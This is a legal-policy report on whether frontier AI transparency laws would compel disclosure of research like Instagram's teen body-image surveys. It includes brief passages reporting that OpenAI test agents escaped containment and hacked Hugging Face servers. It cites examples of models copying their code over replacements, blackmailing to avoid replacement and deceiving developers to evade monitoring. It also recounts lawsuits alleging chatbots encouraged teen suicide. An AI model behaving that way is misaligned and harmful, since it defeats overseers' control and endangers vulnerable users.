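# Would frontier AI transparency laws have compelled disclosure of Instagram's teen mental-health research?

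## What Instagram's research found and how to test the laws against it

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at the photo-sharing app Instagram ran surveys and focus groups on its users' mental health. Many of the teenage girls with body-image problems said the app made those problems worse. Instagram's owner, Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021), kept the results internal. The public learned of them in September 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked slides of the research to *The Wall Street Journal*.

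Since then California, New York and the European Union have adopted laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to publish some information about risk and report some to the authorities. The legislators were mostly concerned with disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. Whether such laws would also require a company to disclose a survey in which teenagers say its product makes them feel worse depends on whom the laws cover, which harms count and what a company has to hand over. It also depends on what evidence Instagram's researchers had, which was narrower than the best-known figure suggests.

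### The November 2019 survey

That figure, "one in three teen girls", comes from a slide deck that circulated inside the company in November 2019. Facebook released the deck two years later, with a note on every slide explaining the survey's design. The respondents were Instagram users aged 13 and over. The survey covered 22 "hard life moments", including loneliness, anxiety, family stress and dissatisfaction with one's body. Each respondent got six of these at random and answered yes or no to whether they had experienced each one in the past 30 days. These screening questions were not about Instagram, and the experiences could have happened anywhere.

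Only respondents who said yes at least once answered the follow-up questions, which were about one of the problems they had reported. They rated how bad the problem had been and how important it was that Instagram support them with it. They also said whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had no impact. The researchers then merged these five answers into "better", "no impact" and "worse".

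So "one in three" is a share of the girls who had already reported a body-image problem. The slide's headline, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," left that out. Facebook's head of research gave fuller results for teenage girls in the company's public reply, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). In the table, the "worse" shares for body image and suicidal thoughts are 100% minus the shares for the other two answers.

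| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

Body image was the only one of twelve problems for which more girls answered "worse" than "better". Estimating the effect among all teenage girls on Instagram would require multiplying the third who answered "worse" by the share of girls who reported the problem. If that share were 40%, for example, the result would be about 13% of all girls. That is a different claim from the one on the slide, though it would still be a great many people on an app with millions of teenage users.

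The sample was also small, with fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answering the questions about body image and Instagram. In a random sample of 150, a result of 32.5% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 40%, and chance alone could explain the gap between "worse" and "better", though only narrowly. The real uncertainty is larger, because the sample was not random and the researchers did not adjust for who chose to respond.

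A second presentation, from March 2020, had almost the same figure. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reports that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. This figure, too, covers only moments when a girl already felt bad. Research from that month also proposed mechanisms. The researchers wrote that the habit of sharing only one's best moments, the pressure to look perfect and an addictive product could together push teenagers towards eating disorders and depression. They also warned that the Explore page, where an algorithm picks the photos and videos, could lead users deep into harmful content. These passages are closer to what a regulator would call a risk assessment than the survey percentages are.

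### The figures on suicidal thoughts

The most serious numbers in the leak come from a different deck, which Instagram's researchers shared inside the company in October 2019. It combined focus groups of 40 teenagers with a survey of 1,296 teenagers in the United States and 1,309 in the United Kingdom. Respondents ticked the feelings they had had in the past month from a list that included "not good enough", "not attractive", and wanting to hurt or kill themselves. Those who ticked any then said whether any of those feelings had started on Instagram. Wells and colleagues reported that 13% of the British and 6% of the American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to the app.

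The denominator is again a problem. According to Facebook's note on the slide, the graph left out every teenager who had one or more of these feelings but said that none had started on Instagram. Facebook estimated that this omission alone roughly doubled the percentages. They represented 16 respondents, whom Facebook put at "about 1%" of everyone who took the survey, though 16 out of 2,605 is 0.6%. Sixteen answers are too few to estimate a rate for a whole country's teenagers. But a safety team would want to follow up when 16 young people say their wish to die began on the company's product, whatever the percentage, and Facebook conceded that even one would be too many.

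The focus group results need even more caution, because the researchers deliberately recruited teenagers with negative experiences. According to one slide, teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and this reaction was "unprompted". But under the discussion guide, moderators were to ask how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

### Publication and Meta's reply

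Several people outside the company had already asked for this kind of information before *The Wall Street Journal* published its article on 14 September 2021. In August 2021 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to request its research on young people's mental health. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that included none of the studies. It called its internal research proprietary and said that confidentiality promoted frank discussion. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who had visited the company's headquarters in January 2020 to talk about teenagers' well-being, told the *Journal* that no one had suggested to him that internal research showed a problem. Top executives had reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it.

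In her reply of 26 September, Raychoudhury objected mainly that the research "did not measure causal relationships between Instagram and real-world issues". The respondents judged the cause themselves, and there was no comparison group. Three days later, Facebook released the two 2019 decks with annotations. Facebook added in the notes that teenagers dissatisfied with their lives also gave gloomier answers about other parts of life, so some may have blamed the app for unhappiness that had other causes. Lawsuits have since revealed more of Meta's research.

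The company was right that a survey of this kind cannot show that Instagram caused anything. The error can run either way, since a girl who doesn't notice the app's effect on her will answer "no impact". A stronger design would change the app for some users at random and compare them with the rest. Facebook did test how changes to the product affected well-being. In a pilot called Project Daisy, it hid the count of "likes" under photos, and its employees reported no change in overall measures of well-being.

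Other parts of the reply are less convincing. The company wrote in its notes that the research was meant to capture users' perceptions "contrary to the objectives stated in this slide", which amounts to admitting that the researchers had described their aims differently in 2019. It also remarked that the October deck used the word "harm" throughout although "evaluating harm really isn't the purpose of the study." Yet the company said that it considered body image and social comparison important issues for its users and was planning product changes accordingly, so the evidence was good enough to guide product work even though it was too weak to establish a cause.

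If a disclosure law applies only once a company has established that its product causes harm, research like Instagram's will never trigger it. If the law applies once there is evidence of a possible risk, the research might trigger it, depending largely on who decides what the evidence shows. Instagram's researchers used the word "harm" in 2019, but the company used "perceptions" in 2021, when senators were asking questions.

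### Two tests

One way to test the laws is to suppose that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act had all been in force when the same company ran the same app and got the same survey results. This is the literal reading of the question of whether these laws would have compelled disclosure of Instagram's research. But laws on AI models apply to those who develop AI models, so the test may end very early. If a photo-sharing app falls outside these laws, we learn nothing from the test about how they treat research on users.

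The other test, the chatbot case, removes that obstacle. Suppose a large AI company, which all three laws plainly cover, surveys the teenagers who use its chatbot. It asks whether they have had trouble with their body image in the past 30 days, and asks those who say yes whether the chatbot made it better or worse. That group includes fewer than 150 girls, a third of whom answer "worse". In another survey, 16 teenagers say that their suicidal thoughts began on the chatbot. The surveys have the same design, numbers and limits as Instagram's. Executives read the researchers' slides, but nobody outside the company hears of the findings.

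The case is hypothetical but plausible. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege, among other things, that the chatbot hurts children and has coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into the product. A company facing such lawsuits has good reason to study how its teenage users are doing and some reason to keep the findings private.

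In this report, a *user-harm finding* is a company's research result that its product harms some people who use it normally. The term includes results as tentative as Instagram's, because a company usually has tentative results long before it has proof.

### The three laws in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. Developers must publish a *transparency report* when they release a frontier model and must report any of four listed kinds of *critical safety incident* within 15 days. Much of the law depends on the definition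 of *catastrophic risk*, which is roughly the risk that a single incident of a listed kind kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in property. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks on which later policy can build. A finding that a product harms its users would seem to be such evidence, but a law's duties may not cover everything that its aim does.

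New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has to report under it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It adopted the thresholds and much of the wording of California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a registration portal is open. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that on 17 November the Attorney General announced a unit that will lead enforcement. Illinois has a similar law, also due to take effect at the start of 2027, which adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

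The relevant part of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, whose providers have had duties since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks, including those to public health. They must also report *serious incidents*, such as a malfunction that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Teenagers' mental health could arguably fall under "public health", but hardly under a threshold of 50 casualties in one incident.

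The American laws may change. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The following month, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to expand its safeguards, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). A proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits and give regulators more say over how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

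Disputes over the existing duties have also begun. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, which may violate SB 53 (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

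The federal government could also override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. At the end of November, it was still unclear whether they would lead to a court ruling before Congress acted.

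The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 23 July. That version would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but it would preserve state protections for minors. This would matter a good deal for the chatbot case, because states could still legislate on chatbots and children even though their frontier AI laws would be restricted. On 19 November, however, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, though the full text was not yet out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report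 that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author. There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December, as Keith noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

### Findings and incidents, publication and confidential reports

Two distinctions run through all three laws, and the answer for the chatbot case depends on both.

An *incident* is an event that happens on a certain day, often to identifiable people, so a deadline can run from it. Under the RAISE Act, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A *finding* is something a company learns by studying many users together. Instagram's survey has no comparable starting point, because any harm had built up over months in girls who did not know of one another, and the researchers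 saw it only as a percentage. Even a strict, fast duty to report incidents can therefore miss a finding entirely. The two can overlap, however. If one of the 16 teenagers had died and someone had connected the death to the app, the company would have had an incident as well as a finding.

The other distinction is who can read what the company discloses. *Publication* makes it available to anyone, as with the transparency report that a developer must put on its website. A *confidential report* goes to an authority and may never become public. New York's law includes both. Incident reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the office must provide a confidential channel for these summaries. From 2028, the office will report on incidents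 each year to the governor and legislature, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

A law can thus compel a company to disclose something without any parent, doctor or outside scientist learning of it. If Facebook had reported the Instagram research confidentially in late 2019, an official with the power to ask for a better study could have seen the slides, but Haidt would still have left the company's headquarters in January 2020 knowing no more than he did. If Facebook had published the research, he and the senators would have seen it too, along with the objections about denominators that the company did not raise in public until 2021. Facebook chose to do neither. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the *Journal* that the company had several reasons for not routinely giving regulators its research, but that it ought to find a way to share high-level overviews of what it was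 learning.

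## Whether Instagram or its owner would be covered

Even if all three laws had been in force in November 2019, when the slides on body image circulated inside Facebook, the company would have had duties under them only if it had developed a model they cover.

### The definitions in California and New York

Both state laws start from a broad definition of an AI model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Instagram's photo-ranking software would meet this definition because it uses what a user has viewed and liked to infer what to show next.

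But most of the duties apply to a much smaller group of models. The model must first be a *foundation model*, which means that it was trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The language model behind a chatbot fits easily, because the same model can summarise a contract, write computer code and discuss a teenager's problems. A ranking system is a poor fit because its output is limited to predictions, such as how likely someone is to like a photo or linger over it, although its data may be broad enough given how many people use Instagram.

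A foundation model has to meet all three conditions, and a system that produces scores seems to lack generality of output. It might meet the adaptability condition, because neither statute defines "distinctive" and one could argue that a single large model that chooses photos, suggests accounts and selects advertisements is doing distinct tasks.

Even if a court accepted that argument, the ranking system would not meet the threshold of 10^26 training operations for a frontier model. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about 1/300 of the threshold. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, or a fifth of the threshold. No publicly known model from the years of the Instagram research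 came close. If SB 53 had been in force in 2019 with its present thresholds, it would probably not have applied to any developer.

That makes the first test a little unfair, since legislators chose the threshold with the models of 2025 in mind. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions to reflect current frontier models. A law written in 2019 would presumably have had a lower threshold, but it still would not have covered Instagram, because a ranking system of any size is not a foundation model.

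Facebook's revenue was more than $55 billion in 2018, over a hundred times the $500 million threshold. Instagram would also have passed the revenue test, even as a separate company, because the test counts the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. But the test only separates large frontier developers from small ones, and a company without a frontier model is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

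New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text of the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause and may therefore reach developers outside California, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Location would not have exempted Facebook from either law, because it was a Californian company with users in New York.

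### The definitions in the EU

The EU rules have no revenue test. They apply to providers of *general-purpose AI models*, a term close to the American "foundation model". According to the European Commission, such a model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. A provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name.

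The legal definition sets no threshold for training computation, so the Commission added one in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large data set takes roughly that much computation. GPT-3 would have met these criteria in 2020, so the EU rules, unlike the American ones, would have covered at least one model that existed at the time.

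Instagram's ranking system would still not have been covered, because it orders other people's photos and generates no text or images of its own. A model does not qualify on computation alone. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the guidelines exclude models limited to narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images. Ranking a feed looks similar, but the guidelines do not settle the matter because they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

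The duties on systemic risks and serious incidents apply only to general-purpose models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, a law firm's annotated copy of the Act, shows that one of the two ways a model can enter this group is by having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so by outside estimates GPT-4 would be above the European threshold and below the American one. The provider of a model above the European threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception.

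The other way is for the Commission to designate a model itself, using criteria that include the number of users. But it can designate only general-purpose models, and a ranking system is not one, however many users it has. Instagram's influence came from its enormous audience rather than technical sophistication, but this route would still not reach it.

The AI Act also regulates *AI systems*, meaning complete applications. Its definition expressly includes systems that generate recommendations, so Instagram's feed probably qualifies. However, the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems; the European Commission cites an estimate of 85% from when it was preparing the proposal. The Act does ban certain AI systems that manipulate people harmfully or exploit their vulnerabilities. A regulator might try to use that ban against a feed that harmed teenagers, but the ban does not require a company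 to disclose research about the feed.

### Meta's position in 2026

Meta now develops the kind of model that these laws are about. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that, on Meta's own benchmark figures, the model was competitive with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on many tasks but did not beat them on all. Muse Spark runs the company's assistant, Meta AI, and is plainly a foundation model in the American sense and a general-purpose model in the European sense.

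It is less certain whether Muse Spark took more than 10^26 operations. Meta's policy on catastrophic risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, treats a model as "frontier" if it took at least 10^26 operations or is likely to have sufficiently advanced capabilities in dangerous areas. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of 28 April 2026 describes Meta's assessment of the model under this policy. But Muse Spark could have qualified on capability alone, so the assessment doesn't show how much computation went into it.

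The European threshold is easier to meet. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and a newer model that competes with the best is unlikely to have needed much less. Muse Spark is therefore very likely a model with systemic risk if Meta supplies it in the EU, and quite possibly a frontier model under the state laws.

Outsiders may soon have better evidence about whether Meta is covered. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. If Meta is on the list, it has accepted that the law covers it. The European Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

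SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Meta has published one, but this is weak evidence that it considers itself bound by the law. The second version, dated 7 April 2026, does match the statute on several points. Meta promises to review it at least once a year, to justify changes and to explain redactions in its reports on new models. It also says it will give authorities, "as appropriate", summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The evidence is weak because the first version appeared in February 2025, nearly eight months before California enacted the law.

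The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. To be included, a risk must meet four criteria, one of which is that the harm is either felt at once or impossible to remedy. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually" and leaves these to other safety processes. If Instagram worsened girls' body image, it did so over months of use. A survey that found the same effect from Muse Spark would therefore go to a different part of the company from the one that writes its reports on catastrophic risk.

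Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice when it came out, PPC Land reported in July 2025. Meta may have signed since, but the AI Act binds the providers it covers whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses.

Timing could matter more. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large initial training run as one model, so a version released in 2026 can still have the later deadline. This is less likely for Muse Spark because it is the first of a new family, but it depends on technical details of its training.

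### A model and the product around it

Even if Meta is a large frontier developer and Muse Spark is a model with systemic risk, the laws would not cover Meta's research on Instagram for that reason alone. Their duties apply to the company's models, not to everything it sells.

The state laws require a developer to have a framework for its frontier models, issue a transparency report when it releases one, and report incidents involving one. The rule on affiliates doesn't extend these duties to the affiliates' other products, because it only combines the companies' revenue. EU law makes the same distinction between models and products. It treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, and its rules on general-purpose models apply to the provider of the model.

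There is a sensible reason not to extend duties from the model to the whole company. Suppose two companies run identical photo-sharing apps and one also trains a large language model. If the duties covered the whole company, only the one with the model would have to disclose its research on the app, although both apps did teenagers the same harm. But users encounter a model only as part of a product, and the product's notifications, default settings or design may be what makes someone feel worse. A law that covers only models can easily miss this kind of harm.

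Legislators in both states had companies' own research in mind. Both laws open with a finding that "industry actors conduct internal research on their technologies' impacts" and that public trust would benefit from more information. But that information is about "frontier AI capabilities", and a statute's findings create no duty.

Meta also offers its assistant inside Instagram, so whether its research on users could fall under the laws depends largely on what it asks them. If it asks teenage girls about the photos in their feed, the results concern the ranking system and remain outside all three laws. If it asks about their conversations with Meta AI, the results concern the use of Muse Spark, even though the conversations took place inside a photo-sharing app. The state laws disregard harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute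 to the harm, so a developer cannot avoid them simply by putting its model in an app.

Instagram's researchers asked whether *Instagram* had made a problem better or worse, and that question falls in between. A girl who uses both the feed and the assistant may answer "worse" because of either, and the company could reasonably say that the survey was about the app. Only a separate question about the assistant would link the result to the model. The company decides which questions its researchers ask, so a legal team that wanted to avoid disclosing such results would have reason to prefer the question about Instagram as a whole.

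What is covered would also change if Meta used Muse Spark to choose the photos on Instagram's Explore page. The European Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others. SB 53 is less clear, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, and someone scrolling through photos is not obviously using the model that picked them.

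In the EU, putting the assistant inside Instagram may even take it further from the AI Act's reporting system. Instagram is a very large online platform under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has its own rules on risk. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118 AI Act and Digital Services Act when embedding AI models*, models embedded in such platforms come under those rules, and the corresponding duties in the AI Act should be presumed fulfilled unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge in the model. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU's 2026 amendments keep this approach for embedded AI systems: assessment starts with the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, but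 these two weigh against using the AI Act to obtain research on Instagram.

The first test therefore fails at this step under all three laws. Facebook had no covered model in 2019, and the models Meta has built since do not make the laws apply to a survey about Instagram's feed. The following sections use the chatbot case, in which the covered model is itself the product teenagers use and the researchers ask about it by name.

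## Which harms count under the California and New York laws

In the chatbot case, both state laws apply because the company is a large frontier developer and its chatbot runs on a frontier model. Whether the company must disclose its survey depends mostly on the definition of *catastrophic risk*, because nearly everything the laws require a developer to assess, publish or report is tied to that term.

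### The definition of catastrophic risk

California's definition, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, has five parts:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm.
3. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
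5. In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

The amending bill from the New York State Senate repeats this almost word for word. A risk must meet all five conditions, but short summaries of the law can make this easy to miss. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes catastrophic risks simply as outcomes that could lead to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the casualties and the kinds of conduct as alternatives. Under either description, a product that slowly made thousands of teenagers ill might seem to qualify.

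The survey in the chatbot case comes closest to meeting the first condition. The definition covers risk, so the harm need not have happened yet, and nobody needs to have proved its cause. Executives who had read that a third of the girls with a body-image problem say the chatbot makes it worse could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They could still argue that the risk was not material, a word neither statute defines, because fewer than 150 girls answered and there was no comparison group. But Facebook's main objection in 2021, that its research did not measure causal relationships, would carry less weight under this definition than under a law that applied only to proven harm.

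The material contribution requirement could also be met, because the chatbot does not have to be the only or main cause of a girl's distress. However, the definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If the chatbot contributed to an eating disorder by repeating a crash diet from a website, the company could rely on this exclusion. It would have more trouble doing so if the harm came from months of personal conversation, since no website would give the girl similar personal encouragement.

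The third condition is harder to meet. Feeling worse about one's body is hardly a "serious injury" in a phrase that puts injury next to death. An eating disorder that sends a girl to hospital might be one. The statutes do not define the term, and elsewhere they use "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury". Courts often assume that legislators who use different words mean different things, so "serious injury" arguably includes severe psychiatric illness. The survey would not establish whether anyone had suffered a serious injury, because its questions covered whether a problem had got better or worse, not diagnoses.

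The harm to teens is unlikely to meet the alternative threshold of $1 billion in property damage. Families may spend a lot on treatment, but medical bills probably don't count as a loss of property. An earlier draft of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", but the final text dropped the reference to money.

### A worked example

The last two conditions rule out the survey whatever the numbers. Suppose that 20 million teenage girls use the chatbot and that 40% of them have had a body-image problem in the past 30 days. Both figures are assumptions for the sake of illustration. Suppose also that 32.5% of the girls with a problem say the chatbot made it worse, as in Instagram's survey. Then the number of girls who say the chatbot made their body image worse is:

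20,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.325 = 2,600,000

If the true share who would answer "worse" lay anywhere between 25% and 40%, the total would be between 2 million and 3.2 million.

Suppose that one in every thousand of these 2.6 million girls becomes seriously ill and that the chatbot materially contributed each time. That makes 2,600 serious injuries, 52 times the number in the statutes. The risk still isn't catastrophic in the legal sense, because the girls had different conversations over different months and fell ill separately. If each illness is its own incident, no incident has more than one victim. By contrast, the risk that a model would on its own attack a hospital's computers and seriously injure 51 patients would count as catastrophic.

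A lawyer who wanted to bring the 2,600 injuries within the definition could try to trace them to one event. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. If an update like that harmed many teenagers at once, its release might be the "single incident", a term that neither statute defines. This argument is reasonable, but the case would still fail the fifth condition, because making users feel worse is not one of the things the statutes list.

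The closest item on the list is conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it. Making a girl feel worse about her body is not a crime. Deliberately encouraging someone to kill themselves is a felony in California, but it is usually a separate offence from murder, and the list does not include it. So even a risk of dozens of suicides a year, each after long conversations with the same model, would probably fall outside the definition.

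### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers must also report four kinds of *critical safety incident*, and not all of them involve large numbers of casualties.

| What happened | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Someone accessed, changed or copied out the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk came about | Harm resulting from it |
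| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this | Evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk, though no actual harm |

In the chatbot case, nobody has tampered with the weights, no catastrophic risk has come about and the model has not deceived its developer. The only remaining category is loss of control, which counts if it causes a single death or bodily injury, even without signs of a wider catastrophe. This category is therefore the most likely to cover harm to an individual user under either law.

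The survey's main result, the percentage of girls who feel worse about their bodies, would still not be such an incident, because it is not a death or a bodily injury. Neither are the suicidal thoughts of the 16 teenagers. But if some respondents said they had hurt themselves after the chatbot encouraged it, the company would have reason to look for specific injuries. Whether it had to report them would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", another term that neither statute defines.

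### Loss of control and Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT are a good test of the term. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the best known, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a farewell note. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

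Many similar suits have followed. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that one of them, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, has joined a dozen others in a consolidated case in California's state courts. In April 2026 a federal judge let a parallel suit over the man's own death proceed. The judge was ruling on whether the two suits could run at the same time and did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

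Adam Raine died in April 2025, before SB 53 was in its final form, so OpenAI had no duty under it to report his death. Mathias Habib, by contrast, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, nearly four months after the law took effect, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). His parents allege that over three months ChatGPT steered him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. They say he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that the platform alerted neither them nor the authorities.

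Suppose that a court accepted allegations like these and that the model was a frontier model. Had OpenAI lost control of it?

There is a serious argument that the developer had lost control of the chatbot. A developer controls a chatbot largely through rules about what it may say, which are built in through training and standing instructions. If the chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide for weeks despite rules against it, the developer's control has failed in the respect that mattered most to that user. The text of the statutes offers some support for this argument. Deception counts as an incident only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and legislators could have put the same limit on loss of control but did not.

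The legislative history also supports counting some chatbot harms as loss of control. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 staff analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes loss of control as a malfunction in which models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". A chatbot discussing suicide with a 15-year-old while no adult is watching fits that description. The analysis also gives the example of a system that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. That system pursued the wrong goal without escaping anyone's control. A chatbot that kept a distressed teenager talking because its training had rewarded long conversations would be doing something similar.

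The opposing argument is that a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop, correct or monitor its model. OpenAI could have ended the conversations, changed the model's instructions or withdrawn the model. The Habibs' own claim depends on OpenAI having been able to intervene, because they accuse it of failing to step in although it had the technical ability to flag dangerous conversations or restrict users. On this view, a company that could have intervened and did not is at fault for failing to use its control, not for losing it.

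Most of the committee's other examples also concern models that act against the people overseeing them. One model copied its own code over the version due to replace it, and another used blackmail in a test when it was about to be replaced. SB 53's findings, the statements of purpose at the start of the law, mention loss of control alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. New York's version leaves out these examples, so this argument is weaker there. If every breach of a developer's rules counted, a company would have to report each time a chatbot gave someone bad medical advice against its instructions and the person came to harm.

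A court would probably require that the developer had lost the ability to stop or correct the model, since this fits better with the rest of the law. But the text does not rule out the wider meaning, so a cautious company might report a death like Mathias Habib's. New York's act has a section on rulemaking, so the state's new AI office may be able to clarify the term. Even under the wider meaning, the company would be reporting one person's death or injury and could keep the survey private.

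### Why lawmakers drew the line here

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised legislators to concentrate on *marginal risk*, meaning risk beyond what society is already used to from earlier technologies such as search engines.

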